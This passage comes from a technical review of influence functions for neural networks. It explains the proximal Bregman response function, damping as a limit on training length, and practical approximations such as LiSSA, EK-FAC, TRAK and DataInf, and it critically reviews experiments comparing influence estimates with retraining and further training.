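The PBRF values no longer include the extra-training effect of +1, and removing it didn't require a second run. But each value is about 0.02 lower than the effect of retraining to convergence. The model is still below the average target of 10, so even an average example was pulling it upwards, and removing that example moves the model down slightly. Subtracting an example's loss without rescaling the remaining loss caused the same bias in the previous sections. Subtracting the average influence over all 100 targets gives −0.10, 0 and +0.10, which agrees with retraining to convergence.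 This agreement is not guaranteed in a deep network, because the curvature at the stopping point may differ from the curvature at any minimum the network would later reach.

The PBRF also has a definite end point, so the experimenter chooses a damping strength instead of a length for the continuation.

### Recovering the influence function

The influence function follows from the PBRF when the parameters move only slightly. Let $d = \theta - \theta^f$ be the movement. The output on $x_j$ changes by about $J_j d$, where the matrix $J_j$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The divergence starts at zero with zero slope, so it is approximately $\frac12 (J_j d)^\top H_j (J_j d)$, where $H_j$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Replacing the removed example's loss with its linear approximation as well turns the objective, apart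 from a constant, into

$$\tfrac12\, d^\top G\, d \;-\; \epsilon\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta^f)^\top d \;+\; \tfrac{\delta}{2}\, d^\top d, \qquad G = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n J_j^\top H_j J_j .$$

Setting the gradient to zero at $\epsilon = 1/n$ gives

$$d = \frac1n\,(G+\delta I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta^f).$$

This is the damped influence function with $G$, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, in place of the full Hessian. (The preprint by Bae and colleagues omits the factor of ½ in the quadratic expansion, but its final formula is the same.)

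Researchers usually treat $G$ as an approximation to the Hessian of the training loss. The Hessian also has a term that multiplies the slope of the loss by the curvature of the network's outputs, and this term can make the total curvature negative. In the PBRF, the slope of the divergence at $\theta^f$ is zero, so the term disappears and $G$ is exact. The eigenvalues of $G$ are never negative, and adding $\delta$ makes them all positive, so the inverse exists wherever training stopped.

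Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* that Teso and colleagues first proposed the formula as an approximation to the classical influence function. Bae and colleagues later justified it by supplying the optimisation problem that it solves to first order.

### Five steps from retraining to influence estimates

To find out why influence estimates disagree with retraining, Bae and colleagues moved from one to the other in five steps. They trained each network on the full dataset for $K$ epochs, picked 20 training examples at random, and computed six sets of parameters for each example.

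| Parameters | Starting point | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | Original initialisation | Training loss without the example |
| Warm start | $\theta^f$ | Training loss without the example |
| Proximal warm start | $\theta^f$ | The same, plus the penalty on distance from $\theta^f$ |
| PBRF | $\theta^f$ | The PBRF objective |
| Linearised PBRF | $\theta^f$ | The quadratic approximation above |
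| Influence estimate | $\theta^f$ | The same approximation, solved with LiSSA |

The cold start ran for $1.5K$ epochs, using the original batch order for the first $K$. The four other training runs each lasted $K/2$ epochs. LiSSA estimates the product of the inverse of the damped curvature matrix and a gradient without computing the inverse. It repeatedly multiplies by the matrix itself, up to 10,000 times in these experiments. Stopping the iteration early acts like extra damping.

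The size of each step between neighbouring rows is the average distance between the two models' outputs on the training data. Bae and colleagues call the first three steps the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps, because the models on either side are answers to different questions. The last two steps are the linearisation error and the solver error.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
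|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected network, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Fully connected network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
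| Two-layer Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

ResNet-20 is a 20-layer image classifier, an autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, and Penn Treebank is a collection of English text. Linearisation and solver errors make up only 5% of the sum of the five distances in the Transformer, and even less in the other networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that the influence estimates are mostly accurate answers to a different question. But the proximity gap is not always large. It is barely larger than the solver error on Concrete, and smaller than the solver error for AlexNet.

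These distances are weaker evidence than they look. They include shifts that all removals share, which may not affect the ranking of the examples. In the model with 100 targets, such a shift was 20 times the adjusted effect of removing the target of 20. The last two distances also compare models that are still very close to $\theta^f$, so they would be small in absolute terms even if the approximation were poor. On Concrete, where the targets have a standard deviation of 1, a linearisation error reported as 0.000 is below 0.0005, but removing a typical target from a set of 1,000 with the same standard deviation changes their mean by only about 0.001.

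The warm-start and non-convergence gaps may also share a cause. They are almost equal on Concrete, and for the fully connected network on MNIST they are 0.208 and 0.211, with spreads of 0.732 and 0.745. The spreads are more than three times the averages, which suggests that one or two runs produced most of both gaps. If a warm-start run moves far from $\theta^f$, it can end up far from both the cold-start model and the PBRF, so the same movement adds to both gaps. The sum of the five distances is an upper bound on the distance between retraining and the influence estimate, and it may be much larger than that distance.

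Bae and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth when they computed the PBRF and its linearised version for the fully connected networks, the autoencoder and the convolutional networks. A lower learning rate reduces minibatch noise and limits how far the parameters can move during a run, so this change may also account for part of the non-convergence gap.

### Agreement with the PBRF

Correlations are a better test because a shift shared by all removals doesn't affect them. Bae and colleagues measured changes in test loss in three ways for five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, and compared each set of measurements with the predicted changes. The preprint and the conference version report the same values.

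| Network | Cold start, Pearson | Warm start, Pearson | PBRF, Pearson | PBRF, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals, each correlation is imprecise. For ResNet-20, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.57 to 0.92 for the PBRF and −0.43 to 0.46 for the warm start. These intervals don't overlap, so the main contrast between the two methods is clear despite the small sample, but differences between networks are hard to interpret. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, the Pearson correlation is much higher than the Spearman correlation, which suggests that a few large effects fit well while the order of the others is less reliable.

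The exact cold-start correlations deserve little weight, because an appendix to the preprint gives a Pearson correlation of −0.10 instead of −0.55 for what appears to be the same comparison, with the fully connected network on MNIST. The correlation with the PBRF is 0.98 in both places.

For fully connected networks trained on Concrete, Energy and 10% subsets of MNIST and FashionMNIST, Pearson correlations with the PBRF ranged from 0.90 to 0.98. When Bae and colleagues replaced $G$ with the full Hessian, the correlations ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 and were still higher than those for two-stage retraining on every dataset. Spearman correlations fell further, from 0.91–0.94 to 0.71–0.88. These drops fit the derivation, in which $G$ is the exact curvature of the PBRF objective at the final parameters.

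These results show that the first-order formula approximates the PBRF well when one example is removed, but not that the PBRF is the right thing to measure. Bae and colleagues designed the PBRF by changing the objective wherever influence functions in practice depart from classical theory, so the close match is partly a result of that design. For someone who wants to know what would have happened without an example, a correlation of 0.98 with the PBRF doesn't make up for a correlation near zero with retraining.

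A good match between the estimates and the PBRF can be misleading when it comes from stronger damping. In a fully connected network on MNIST, Bae and colleagues found that more damping reduced both the linearisation error and the solver error but widened the proximity gap. The estimates therefore moved closer to the PBRF while the PBRF moved away from ordinary further training. With extremely strong damping, neither the estimates nor the PBRF would move the parameters noticeably, so they would agree almost perfectly.

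A reference of this kind is still useful for improving the calculation. If a developer changes the solver and the correlation with retraining stays near zero, they can't tell from it whether the new solver is better, but they can tell from the correlation with the PBRF. In the proceedings version, Bae and colleagues also explained why Koh and Liang had found LiSSA more accurate than the conjugate gradient method, another way to avoid computing the inverse. Koh and Liang's software used different damping strengths for the two methods.

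A standard less closely tied to one formula, such as the adjusted further training of Wei and colleagues, is better for comparing influence functions with other gradient-based scores.

### Finding mislabelled examples

Bae and colleagues argue that many uses of influence functions never depended on retraining. Their test case was finding mislabelled data. They gave random labels to 10% of the examples in a tenth of MNIST, then ranked the examples by self-influence, which is the effect of removing an example on the loss for that same example. In the influence function this is

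$$\frac1n\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta^f)^\top (G+\delta I)^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i;\theta^f).$$

A mislabelled example tends to get a large score because the network has trouble fitting it and few other examples support its label. The top 20% of the PBRF ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled examples, and influence functions also did much better than random inspection.

This shows that a score can be useful without predicting what retraining would do. But random inspection is a weak baseline. A wrongly labelled image usually has a high loss, so sorting the examples by loss might find many of the same errors without any curvature calculation.

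### What influence functions are good for

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used the PBRF to help justify applying influence functions to large language models. Their paper, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, covered models with up to 52 billion parameters and searched for the training passages that most affected a model's response to a given prompt.

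*Influence functions why what and how*, a tutorial on their paper, derives the same damped formula from the PBRF objective. Even one layer's part of $G$ can be too large to store. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of $G$ has a trillion entries. Grosse and colleagues treated the layers separately and approximated each layer's part with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. In this example, each matrix has a million entries. They also corrected the eigenvalues to make the approximation more accurate.

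A reader of the tutorial asked why the PBRF matters if the real interest is in leave-one-out retraining. The reply was that the PBRF does lose information. For example, an analysis around the final parameters would miss a sudden change that certain data set off early in training. Grosse and colleagues also concede this in their paper. The evidence offered in the PBRF's defence was that the most influential passages shared themes with the prompt in larger models, but often shared only short strings of words with it in smaller ones. On this view, the scores indicate what kind of information a model extracts from a certain type of text.

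That use is reasonable but easy to overstate. A thematically related passage looks like a plausible source for a model's answer whether or not the answer would have changed without it. The pattern across model sizes is therefore evidence about how the gradients of different texts relate. To use it as evidence of what caused an answer, we would also need an experiment that changes the data.

*If influence functions are not approximating leave one out*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, accepted the analysis by Bae and colleagues and asked what remained useful. At first the post listed only two kinds of support beyond the theory: individual results looked reasonable, and the scores could find mislabelled examples. Its author saw the main use as suggesting hypotheses about how changing the dataset would affect a model's behaviour, and called for tests that remove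 the data and retrain the model.

In the replies, one commenter noted that researchers at Anthropic had detected that language models fail to generalise across word order. Training on "A is B" does not make a model more likely to produce "B is A". The post's author welcomed this as experimental confirmation and added it to the post. The finding is a real success, but it concerns the effect of adding training text, which is closer to what the PBRF describes than to retraining without a document.

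Another commenter pointed to a tutorial in which predictions from influence functions correlated with the behaviour of models trained on random halves of the data. This result is directly relevant to retraining, but it concerns the combined effect of many examples. A method can predict that combined effect reasonably well without reliably estimating the effect of any single example.

A third reply compared the PBRF to Bayesian updating, with the distance penalty acting as a prior centred on the current parameters. The commenter therefore expected it to disagree with leave-one-out retraining, because learning an example and later learning to do badly on it is different from never having seen it. The two-point problem is an example of this disagreement, because nothing in the PBRF objective pushes the second parameter back to its initial value.

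It is less clear how much the strength of the damping matters. According to the post, Roger Grosse, who worked on both papers, said that the exact value had little influence on the results. But it can matter, as the puzzle about solvers in Koh and Liang's work shows, so a study that depends on small differences between scores should try several values.

### Later versions

Heo and colleagues have since adapted the PBRF to graph neural networks, which make predictions about items connected by links, or edges. Deleting an edge can change the loss on many items at once, so subtracting the loss on one example isn't enough. Their version keeps the two terms that hold the model in place, but it raises the total training loss on the original graph and lowers it on the edited graph. It also covers added edges.

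An edge also affects predictions when the parameters stay fixed, because information travels along it through the network. Heo and colleagues therefore add another derivative for this direct effect. Earlier influence functions for graphs included only the change in the parameters.

In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) use the scores to control a language model's output without retraining it. They build on activation steering, which shifts a model's internal signals towards those it produces for texts that express a chosen concept. Existing methods often weight all the example texts equally, but they give more weight to texts with high influence on the concept. They use the PBRF to interpret a high score as meaning that giving the text more weight would strengthen the concept while changing the model's other predictions relatively little. As the damping grows, the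 curvature matters less and the ranking approaches Grad-Dot's.

They report better results than existing methods of the same type at reducing toxic output, inducing chosen concepts and making answers more truthful. As with mislabelled data, the test is whether the scores improve a practical task, so they don't have to predict the effect of removing a text and retraining.

The linear approximation is less accurate for groups of examples than for single ones. Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the data, because the parameters then move too far for a formula based on derivatives at $\theta^f$. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) compares its group estimates with the full nonlinear PBRF, in which the losses of the whole group change weight together, and deliberately not with the response of the original training objective. A method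 that does well on this test captures how the stopped model responds when its other predictions are held in place, but it could still be wrong about a model trained without the group.

The PBRF has become a common way to explain influence functions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI systems work internally, presents it as a formulation that avoids the unrealistic assumptions of the original. But *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) reports that there is still no universal consensus on how to interpret influence functions in neural networks.

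## Gradient scores as approximations to further training

The PBRF justifies the influence formula by replacing the training loss with another objective. Wei and colleagues keep the ordinary training loss and derive the same formula as an approximation to adjusted further training. Their derivation also produces Grad-Dot. The derivation requires a continuation short enough for the parameters to stay close to $\theta^f$, but not a convex loss or a converged model.

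### Expanding the loss around the final parameters

Let $s$ be the total step that further training takes from $\theta^f$, and let $R_{D'}$ be the training loss on a dataset $D'$. For the full dataset $D$ this is $R$, and for $D_{-i}$ it is $R$ minus $L(z_i;\theta)/n$. Close to $\theta^f$, a second-order Taylor expansion turns the loss into a quadratic function of $s$. Adding a penalty on the length of the step gives

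$$\hat s(D') = \arg\min_s\; \nabla R_{D'}(\theta^f)^\top s + \tfrac12\, s^\top \nabla^2 R_{D'}(\theta^f)\, s + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\|s\|^2 .$$

The penalty keeps the step inside the region where the expansion is accurate. It also ensures that the quadratic has a minimum, provided the damping $\delta$ is larger than the size of any negative eigenvalue. Otherwise, the quadratic can fall without limit in a direction of negative curvature. The ResNet that Schioppa and colleagues studied had a curvature of about −5 in one direction, so it would need a damping above about 5. With the Gauss-Newton Hessian, any positive damping is enough.

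The score is the difference between the two steps, converted into a change in the output:

$$\nabla g(z,\theta^f)^\top\big(\hat s(D_{-i}) - \hat s(D)\big).$$

The simplest version drops the Hessian term. The full-data step is then $-\nabla R(\theta^f)/\delta$, and the step without the example is $-\big(\nabla R(\theta^f) - \nabla L(z_i;\theta^f)/n\big)/\delta$. The gradient of the training loss appears in both and cancels, which leaves

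$$\frac{1}{n\delta}\,\nabla g(z,\theta^f)^\top \nabla L(z_i;\theta^f).$$

When $g$ is the test loss, this is Grad-Dot multiplied by a constant. The steps above are also the ones gradient descent would take in one full-batch update with a learning rate of $1/\delta$. Grad-Dot therefore gives the exact difference in parameters after the first step of further training, whether or not the model has converged.

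Grad-Cos divides the inner product by the lengths of the two gradients. This division does not follow from the derivation. If two examples have gradients in the same direction but one gradient is ten times as long, removing the example with the longer gradient moves the parameters ten times as far, yet Grad-Cos gives both examples the same score.

Keeping the Hessian $H$ of the training loss at $\theta^f$ leads, for a model at a stationary point, to the damped influence function:

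$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla g(z,\theta^f)^\top (H+\delta I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta^f).$$

The only difference from Grad-Dot is that $H + \delta I$ has replaced $\delta I$.

### Damping as a limit on training length

In a direction of curvature $c$, the damped influence function multiplies the example's gradient by $1/(c+\delta)$, while Grad-Dot multiplies it by $1/\delta$ regardless of curvature. The response formula from the section on non-convergence gives the corresponding multiplier when training actually continues for time $t$. Bae and colleagues suggested that a damped influence function describes gradient descent taking a limited number of steps from the trained parameters, and Bae, Lin and colleagues supplied the conversion $\delta = 1/t$. The next table applies this conversion to a continuation of length 10, using two hypothetical curvatures.

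| Curvature | Continuation, time 10 | Influence function, damping 0.1 | Grad-Dot, same $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 10 |

The influence function is close in both directions. Grad-Dot is close in the flat direction but ten times too large in the steep one, because it ignores the curvature that would have stopped the parameters from moving further. Rescaling the scores can't fix this, since what matters for ranking examples is the weight of one direction relative to the other. That ratio depends on how long the continuation lasts:

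| Training time | Flat weight ÷ steep weight, continuation | Influence function, $\delta = 1/t$ | Grad-Dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 63 | 50 | 1 |

Grad-Dot is a good approximation while the training time is much shorter than $1/c$, where $c$ is the curvature in the steepest direction that matters. After that it becomes less accurate. For positive curvature, the damped formula always gives too small a value, but by at most 23%, and the error is largest when $ct$ is about 1.8. These results assume plain gradient descent and constant curvature, so they are a guide to how damping behaves and may not hold exactly for a real network.

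No single damping value can therefore match further training at every stage. On Concrete, Wei and colleagues continued training at a learning rate of 0.03 with minibatches of 128, or about eight steps per epoch on roughly 900 examples. The training time is 0.24 after one epoch and 120 after all 500, so the matching damping falls from about 4 to about 0.008. They used 0.01 for conjugate gradient and LiSSA throughout, which suits the end of that continuation much better than the beginning. They mention that damping could interpolate between Grad-Dot and influence functions, and the conversion from training time to damping gives a value to try for a given length of training.

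*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* sets its damping from this rule instead of tuning it, but uses the length of the original run because it aims to predict the results of retraining. For a FashionMNIST network trained for 20 epochs, the damping was 0.0052. The same architecture was trained on a version of the data with some random labels for 3 epochs at a third of the learning rate. Its training time (learning rate times epochs) was a twentieth as long, and its damping was about 20 times as large, at 0.10.

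Other researchers treat damping purely as a numerical safeguard. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024), which studies models that generate images, uses a default of $10^{-8}$ to keep the matrix inversion stable. This corresponds to a training length of $10^8$, or a billion steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Nobody would continue training for that long, so a score with so little damping approximates the limit of further training rather than any realistic run. In directions where the loss is too flat for a realistic run to move far, the score may give an example far more weight than the run would.

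### When the model is still improving

The damped influence function above assumes that the full-data step $\hat s(D)$ is zero. If the model has not converged, that step is

$$\hat s(D) = -(H+\delta I)^{-1}\,\nabla R(\theta^f).$$

Proposition 1 of Wei and colleagues covers this case. They reduce the example's weight slightly and apply the implicit function theorem to the quadratic objective, as in the classical derivation. Extrapolating to full removal gives

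$$\hat s(D_{-i}) - \hat s(D) \approx \frac1n\,(H+\delta I)^{-1}\Big(\nabla L(z_i;\theta^f) + \nabla^2 L(z_i;\theta^f)\,\hat s(D)\Big).$$

The new term is the example's own Hessian multiplied by the full-data step. It estimates how much the example's gradient changes as the model continues to improve.

In the earlier model with 100 targets, the full-data step with a damping of 1 moves $\theta$ from 8 to 9, as the continuation did. The table compares the formulas with adjusted further training, using the version that subtracts the removed example's loss.

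| Removed target | Adjusted further training | Influence function | Proposition 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.057 | −0.060 | −0.055 |
| 10 | −0.007 | −0.010 | −0.005 |
| 0 | +0.043 | +0.040 | +0.045 |

The true effect lies between the two estimates. The influence function uses the example's gradient at the start of the continuation, and Proposition 1 uses the example's gradient at the end. In this model every example has the same curvature, so the extra term shifts all the scores equally, which it would not do in a network.

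Standard methods leave the term out. Koh and Liang argued that near a stationary point the full-data step is small, so its product with the small change in the example's weight is negligible. But that change in weight, $1/n$, also multiplies the term they keep, so a large dataset doesn't make the omission any safer. The omission is safe when the full-data step changes the example's gradient by little compared with the gradient itself.

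Dropping the term is safe if the model has converged or the damping is strong enough to make the full-data step very short. It is riskier for an example that the model already fits almost perfectly, because the gradient kept by the standard formula is then close to zero. If further training would worsen the fit to that example, the omitted term may be larger than the one kept. Under the PBRF, the full-data step is exactly zero, so the omitted term is zero too.

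For a model with a single output per example, the Gauss-Newton approximation reduces the correction to multiplying the training example's gradient by a single number, which may be negative. The correction therefore multiplies every score for that training example by the same number, whatever the test example.

Computing the example's Hessian can be awkward, so Wei and colleagues suggest a shortcut for nearly stationary models. The expression in brackets is a first-order estimate of the example's gradient after the full-data step, so one can simply evaluate the gradient there:

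$$\hat s(D_{-i}) - \hat s(D) \approx \frac1n\,(H+\delta I)^{-1}\,\nabla L\big(z_i;\,\theta^f+\hat s(D)\big).$$

The full-data step is the same for every example, so this takes one additional inverse-Hessian product in total. Someone who has already continued training on the full dataset could use the parameters from that run.

When the step is not small, the shortcut can also give a more sensible result than the formula it approximates. In the earlier classifier example, further training raised the probability of the correct class from 0.6 to 0.9, an increase of 1.79 in log-odds. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the log-odds starts at −0.4 and initially changes at a rate of 0.24. The linear correction gives $-0.4 + 0.24 \times 1.79 = +0.03$, so the example appears to push the model in the opposite direction, although the actual slope after the step is still negative, at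 −0.1. Wei and colleagues dropped the extra term in their main analysis to stay consistent with existing methods, but they suggest including it as a starting point for better ones.

### What the practical methods simplify

The Hessian of a large network is too big to invert directly, but the score requires only the product of its inverse and one gradient. Because the Hessian is symmetric, we can compute this product once for the test example and then take its inner product with each training example's gradient. Searching the whole dataset for influential examples still requires computing the gradient of every training example.

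| Method | Simplification |
|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | Finds the product iteratively, without forming the matrix |
| LiSSA | Finds it iteratively from random minibatches |
| EK-FAC | Separates the layers and factorises each layer's curvature |
| TRAK with one model | Compresses the gradients by random projection |
| DataInf | Averages inverses instead of inverting an average |
| Grad-Dot | Ignores curvature |

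**Iterative inversion.** Conjugate gradient and LiSSA work with either the true Hessian or the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$. If $v$ is the test gradient, both look for the vector $x$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\, x^\top (G+\delta I)\,x - x^\top v,$$

because the minimum is at $x = (G+\delta I)^{-1}v$. Conjugate gradient chooses its directions cleverly and needs few iterations, but it copes badly with the noise in minibatch estimates of $G$. LiSSA is essentially minibatch gradient descent on this function, with a step size $\alpha$.

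The number of LiSSA iterations acts like a training length. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* shows that stopping after $J$ iterations has roughly the effect of adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) explains this by showing that, for a quadratic loss, the truncated calculation is identical to differentiating through the same number of gradient descent steps.

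Wei and colleagues ran LiSSA for 5,000 iterations with the largest step size that didn't diverge, chosen from options between 1/10 and 1/500. With a step size of 1/10, stopping early adds 0.002 to their damping of 0.01, and the total of 0.012 is equivalent to a training time of about 83. With a step size of 1/500, it adds 0.1, and the total of 0.11 is equivalent to a training time of about 9. Two LiSSA scores with the same stated damping can therefore approximate very different lengths of further training.

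More iterations reduce this discrepancy, quickly at first and then more slowly. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025), which simulates gradient steps in a similar way, gives the remaining error exactly. Along each direction of curvature $c$, the error is the correct answer's component multiplied by $(1-\alpha(c+\delta))^J$, so flat directions converge last. The paper reports slightly worse results for very long simulations at its largest step size, and suggests that these simulations had left the region where the expansion is valid.

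EK-FAC, the method that Grosse and colleagues used for large language models, avoids LiSSA's iterations by using a factorised approximation of the curvature. The factorisation assumes that a layer's inputs are unrelated to the gradients at its outputs, which is only approximately true. The resulting error, unlike LiSSA's, doesn't shrink with more computation.

ASTRA, the algorithm in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, combines the two approaches by using the EK-FAC inverse to rescale each LiSSA step, so that flat directions no longer take so much longer to converge than steep ones. If ASTRA starts from zero with a step size of 1 and equal damping, its first iteration gives the EK-FAC answer, and later iterations correct it. ASTRA took hundreds of iterations in the paper's experiments, whereas LiSSA may need thousands.

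Arnoldi influence functions, which Wei and colleagues place in the same family, keep only the directions with the largest curvature. This makes inversion trivial but discards the flat directions, which have the largest weights when further training is long.

**Random projection.** TRAK multiplies each example's output gradient by a random matrix to reduce it from $p$ numbers to $k$, often a few thousand. This approximately preserves inner products between gradients and leaves only a $k \times k$ matrix to invert. The full method averages over many trained models, but someone with only a finished model can use only that one. The one-model version that Wei and colleagues describe also has no damping and assumes the loss has the same curvature for every example.

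*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses these approximations for models with fewer parameters than examples and a well-behaved minimum, where retraining and further training should agree. Both the linear approximation of the network and the projection can cause large errors, so TRAK doesn't preserve the exact ranking of the examples, but it still separates examples with large effects from those with small ones. The projection narrows the gap between them. If $k$ is a hundredth of $p$, the paper's estimates imply that the score falls roughly 100-fold when the training and test examples are identical, but only about 10-fold when they are unrelated.

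TRAK's derivation also includes a correction for the curvature lost when an example is removed. It divides the score by 1 minus the example's share of the curvature along its own gradient. In the first toy model, which has five values, that share is 1/5. Dividing the influence estimate of −1.6 by 0.8 gives the true change of −2. Park and colleagues left the correction out of the final method because it made little difference in practice, as expected when each example is a tiny part of the data.

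**Averaged inverses.** DataInf treats the layers separately, like EK-FAC, and builds the curvature matrix from the loss gradients $g_j = \nabla L(z_j;\theta^f)$. It then makes the replacement

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j} g_j g_j^\top + \delta I\Big)^{-1} \approx\; \frac1n\sum_{j}\big(g_j g_j^\top + \delta I\big)^{-1}.$$

Each inverse on the right has a simple formula, so the calculation needs only inner products of gradients. The score for example $i$ within one layer, apart from the factor of $1/n$, becomes

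$$\frac{1}{\delta}\Big(v^\top g_i - \frac1n\sum_j \frac{(v^\top g_j)(g_j^\top g_i)}{\delta + \|g_j\|^2}\Big).$$

The first part is Grad-Dot, and the second is a correction for curvature. Wei and colleagues infer that the correction is usually small, because the cosine similarity between DataInf and Grad-Dot scores was typically above 0.95 in their results.

This is partly because each example contributes less than 1 to the sum of the correction's eigenvalues, and averaging over examples keeps the total below 1. So at most one of the correction's eigenvectors in a layer can lose more than half of its Grad-Dot weight, even if the layer has millions of parameters. The damped influence function, by contrast, halves the weight of every direction whose curvature equals the damping, and reduces it further where the curvature is higher.

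Suppose 1% of the examples have gradients along one direction, each with a squared length of 100, and the other 99% have no gradient in that direction. The average curvature there is 1, so with a damping of 0.1 the correct weight is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. DataInf averages a weight of 10 for the 99% with a weight near zero for the rest, which gives 9.9, close to Grad-Dot's weight of 10.

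## How well gradient scores predict further training

According to the derivations in the previous section, Grad-Dot should match the results of a short continuation of training, and a lightly damped influence function should match those of a long one. Early tests of influence functions in neural networks also used continued training, but mostly as a substitute for retraining that took less compute.

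### Early tests on image classifiers

Koh and Liang trained a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of MNIST for 500,000 steps. We know the network had not converged because another 500,000 steps, each on the full training set, lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was not positive definite, so they added a damping term of 0.01.

They then chose a misclassified test image and the 100 training images with the largest influence scores for it. They removed these images one at a time and trained for 30,000 further steps, 6% of the original number. The Pearson correlation between the predicted and measured changes in the test loss was 0.86.

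Koh and Liang didn't subtract a full-data run, but they explained in an appendix why extra training shouldn't distort the comparison. They considered a Newton step, which moves to the stationary point of a local quadratic approximation. Near a minimum, one part of this step is the effect of extra training, and the influence function tracks the other part. The extra-training part is the same for every removed example, so it doesn't change the Pearson correlation.

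The choice of images probably helped, because a correlation is easier to detect when the effects vary widely. If the prediction errors stayed the same size but the effects varied only a fifth as much, a correlation of 0.86 would fall to 0.32. Similarly, in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested a similar network and found high correlations for the most influential training images but much lower ones for images around the 30th percentile of influence scores.

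### Depth, width and weight decay

Basu and colleagues tested whether the method worked for other networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, which is small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. They trained small networks on the full dataset for 60,000 steps, then, for one flower at a time, continued for 7,500 steps without it. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

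For larger networks, they removed the 40 most influential training images and continued training for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives the Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
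| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, the correlations are lower for deeper networks and for training without weight decay. On CIFAR-10, three of the five networks have higher correlations without weight decay. With 40 removals, a correlation of 0.44 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.66, so most differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. The Spearman correlation also varies widely between test images, from 0.38 to 0.92 in the small network with weight decay.

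All these measurements come from further training, and Basu and colleagues neither subtracted a full-data run nor averaged over seeds. Skipping the subtraction probably had little effect on the correlations, because each one concerns only one test image. Random training order is a more serious problem if it differed between runs, but it can't explain the results on Iris, where every step used the full dataset.

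The problem was most obvious on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images. Basu and colleagues removed 50 influential images one at a time and continued training a ResNet-50 for two epochs. For both of the test images they chose, the correlation between the influence estimates and the measured changes in loss was below 0.15. When they trained the original model for two more epochs with nothing removed, the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. They concluded that such changes could hide the effect of removing one image, and suggested removing groups instead. A low correlation with measurements this noisy is therefore weak evidence against influence functions.

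Basu and colleagues also argued that further training is close to retraining. In their comparison, the two procedures ended at similar parameters, and influence estimates had similar correlations with the results of both. But similar correlations don't show that the procedures agree. If two sets of measurements each have a correlation of 0.5 with the same predictions, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

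Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of depth or width. They attributed the earlier result to a lack of statistical testing. But they continued training only the last layer. With the other layers fixed, the cross-entropy loss is convex in that layer's weights, so their test avoids much of the difficulty that depth might cause.

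On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Epifano and colleagues also found poor correlations in all but the smallest network. The test loss of a fully connected network on MNIST jumped sharply during further training, which suggested that the model was leaving the minimum it had reached. They concluded that the validation procedure might be causing the apparent fragility.

### Why predictions fade

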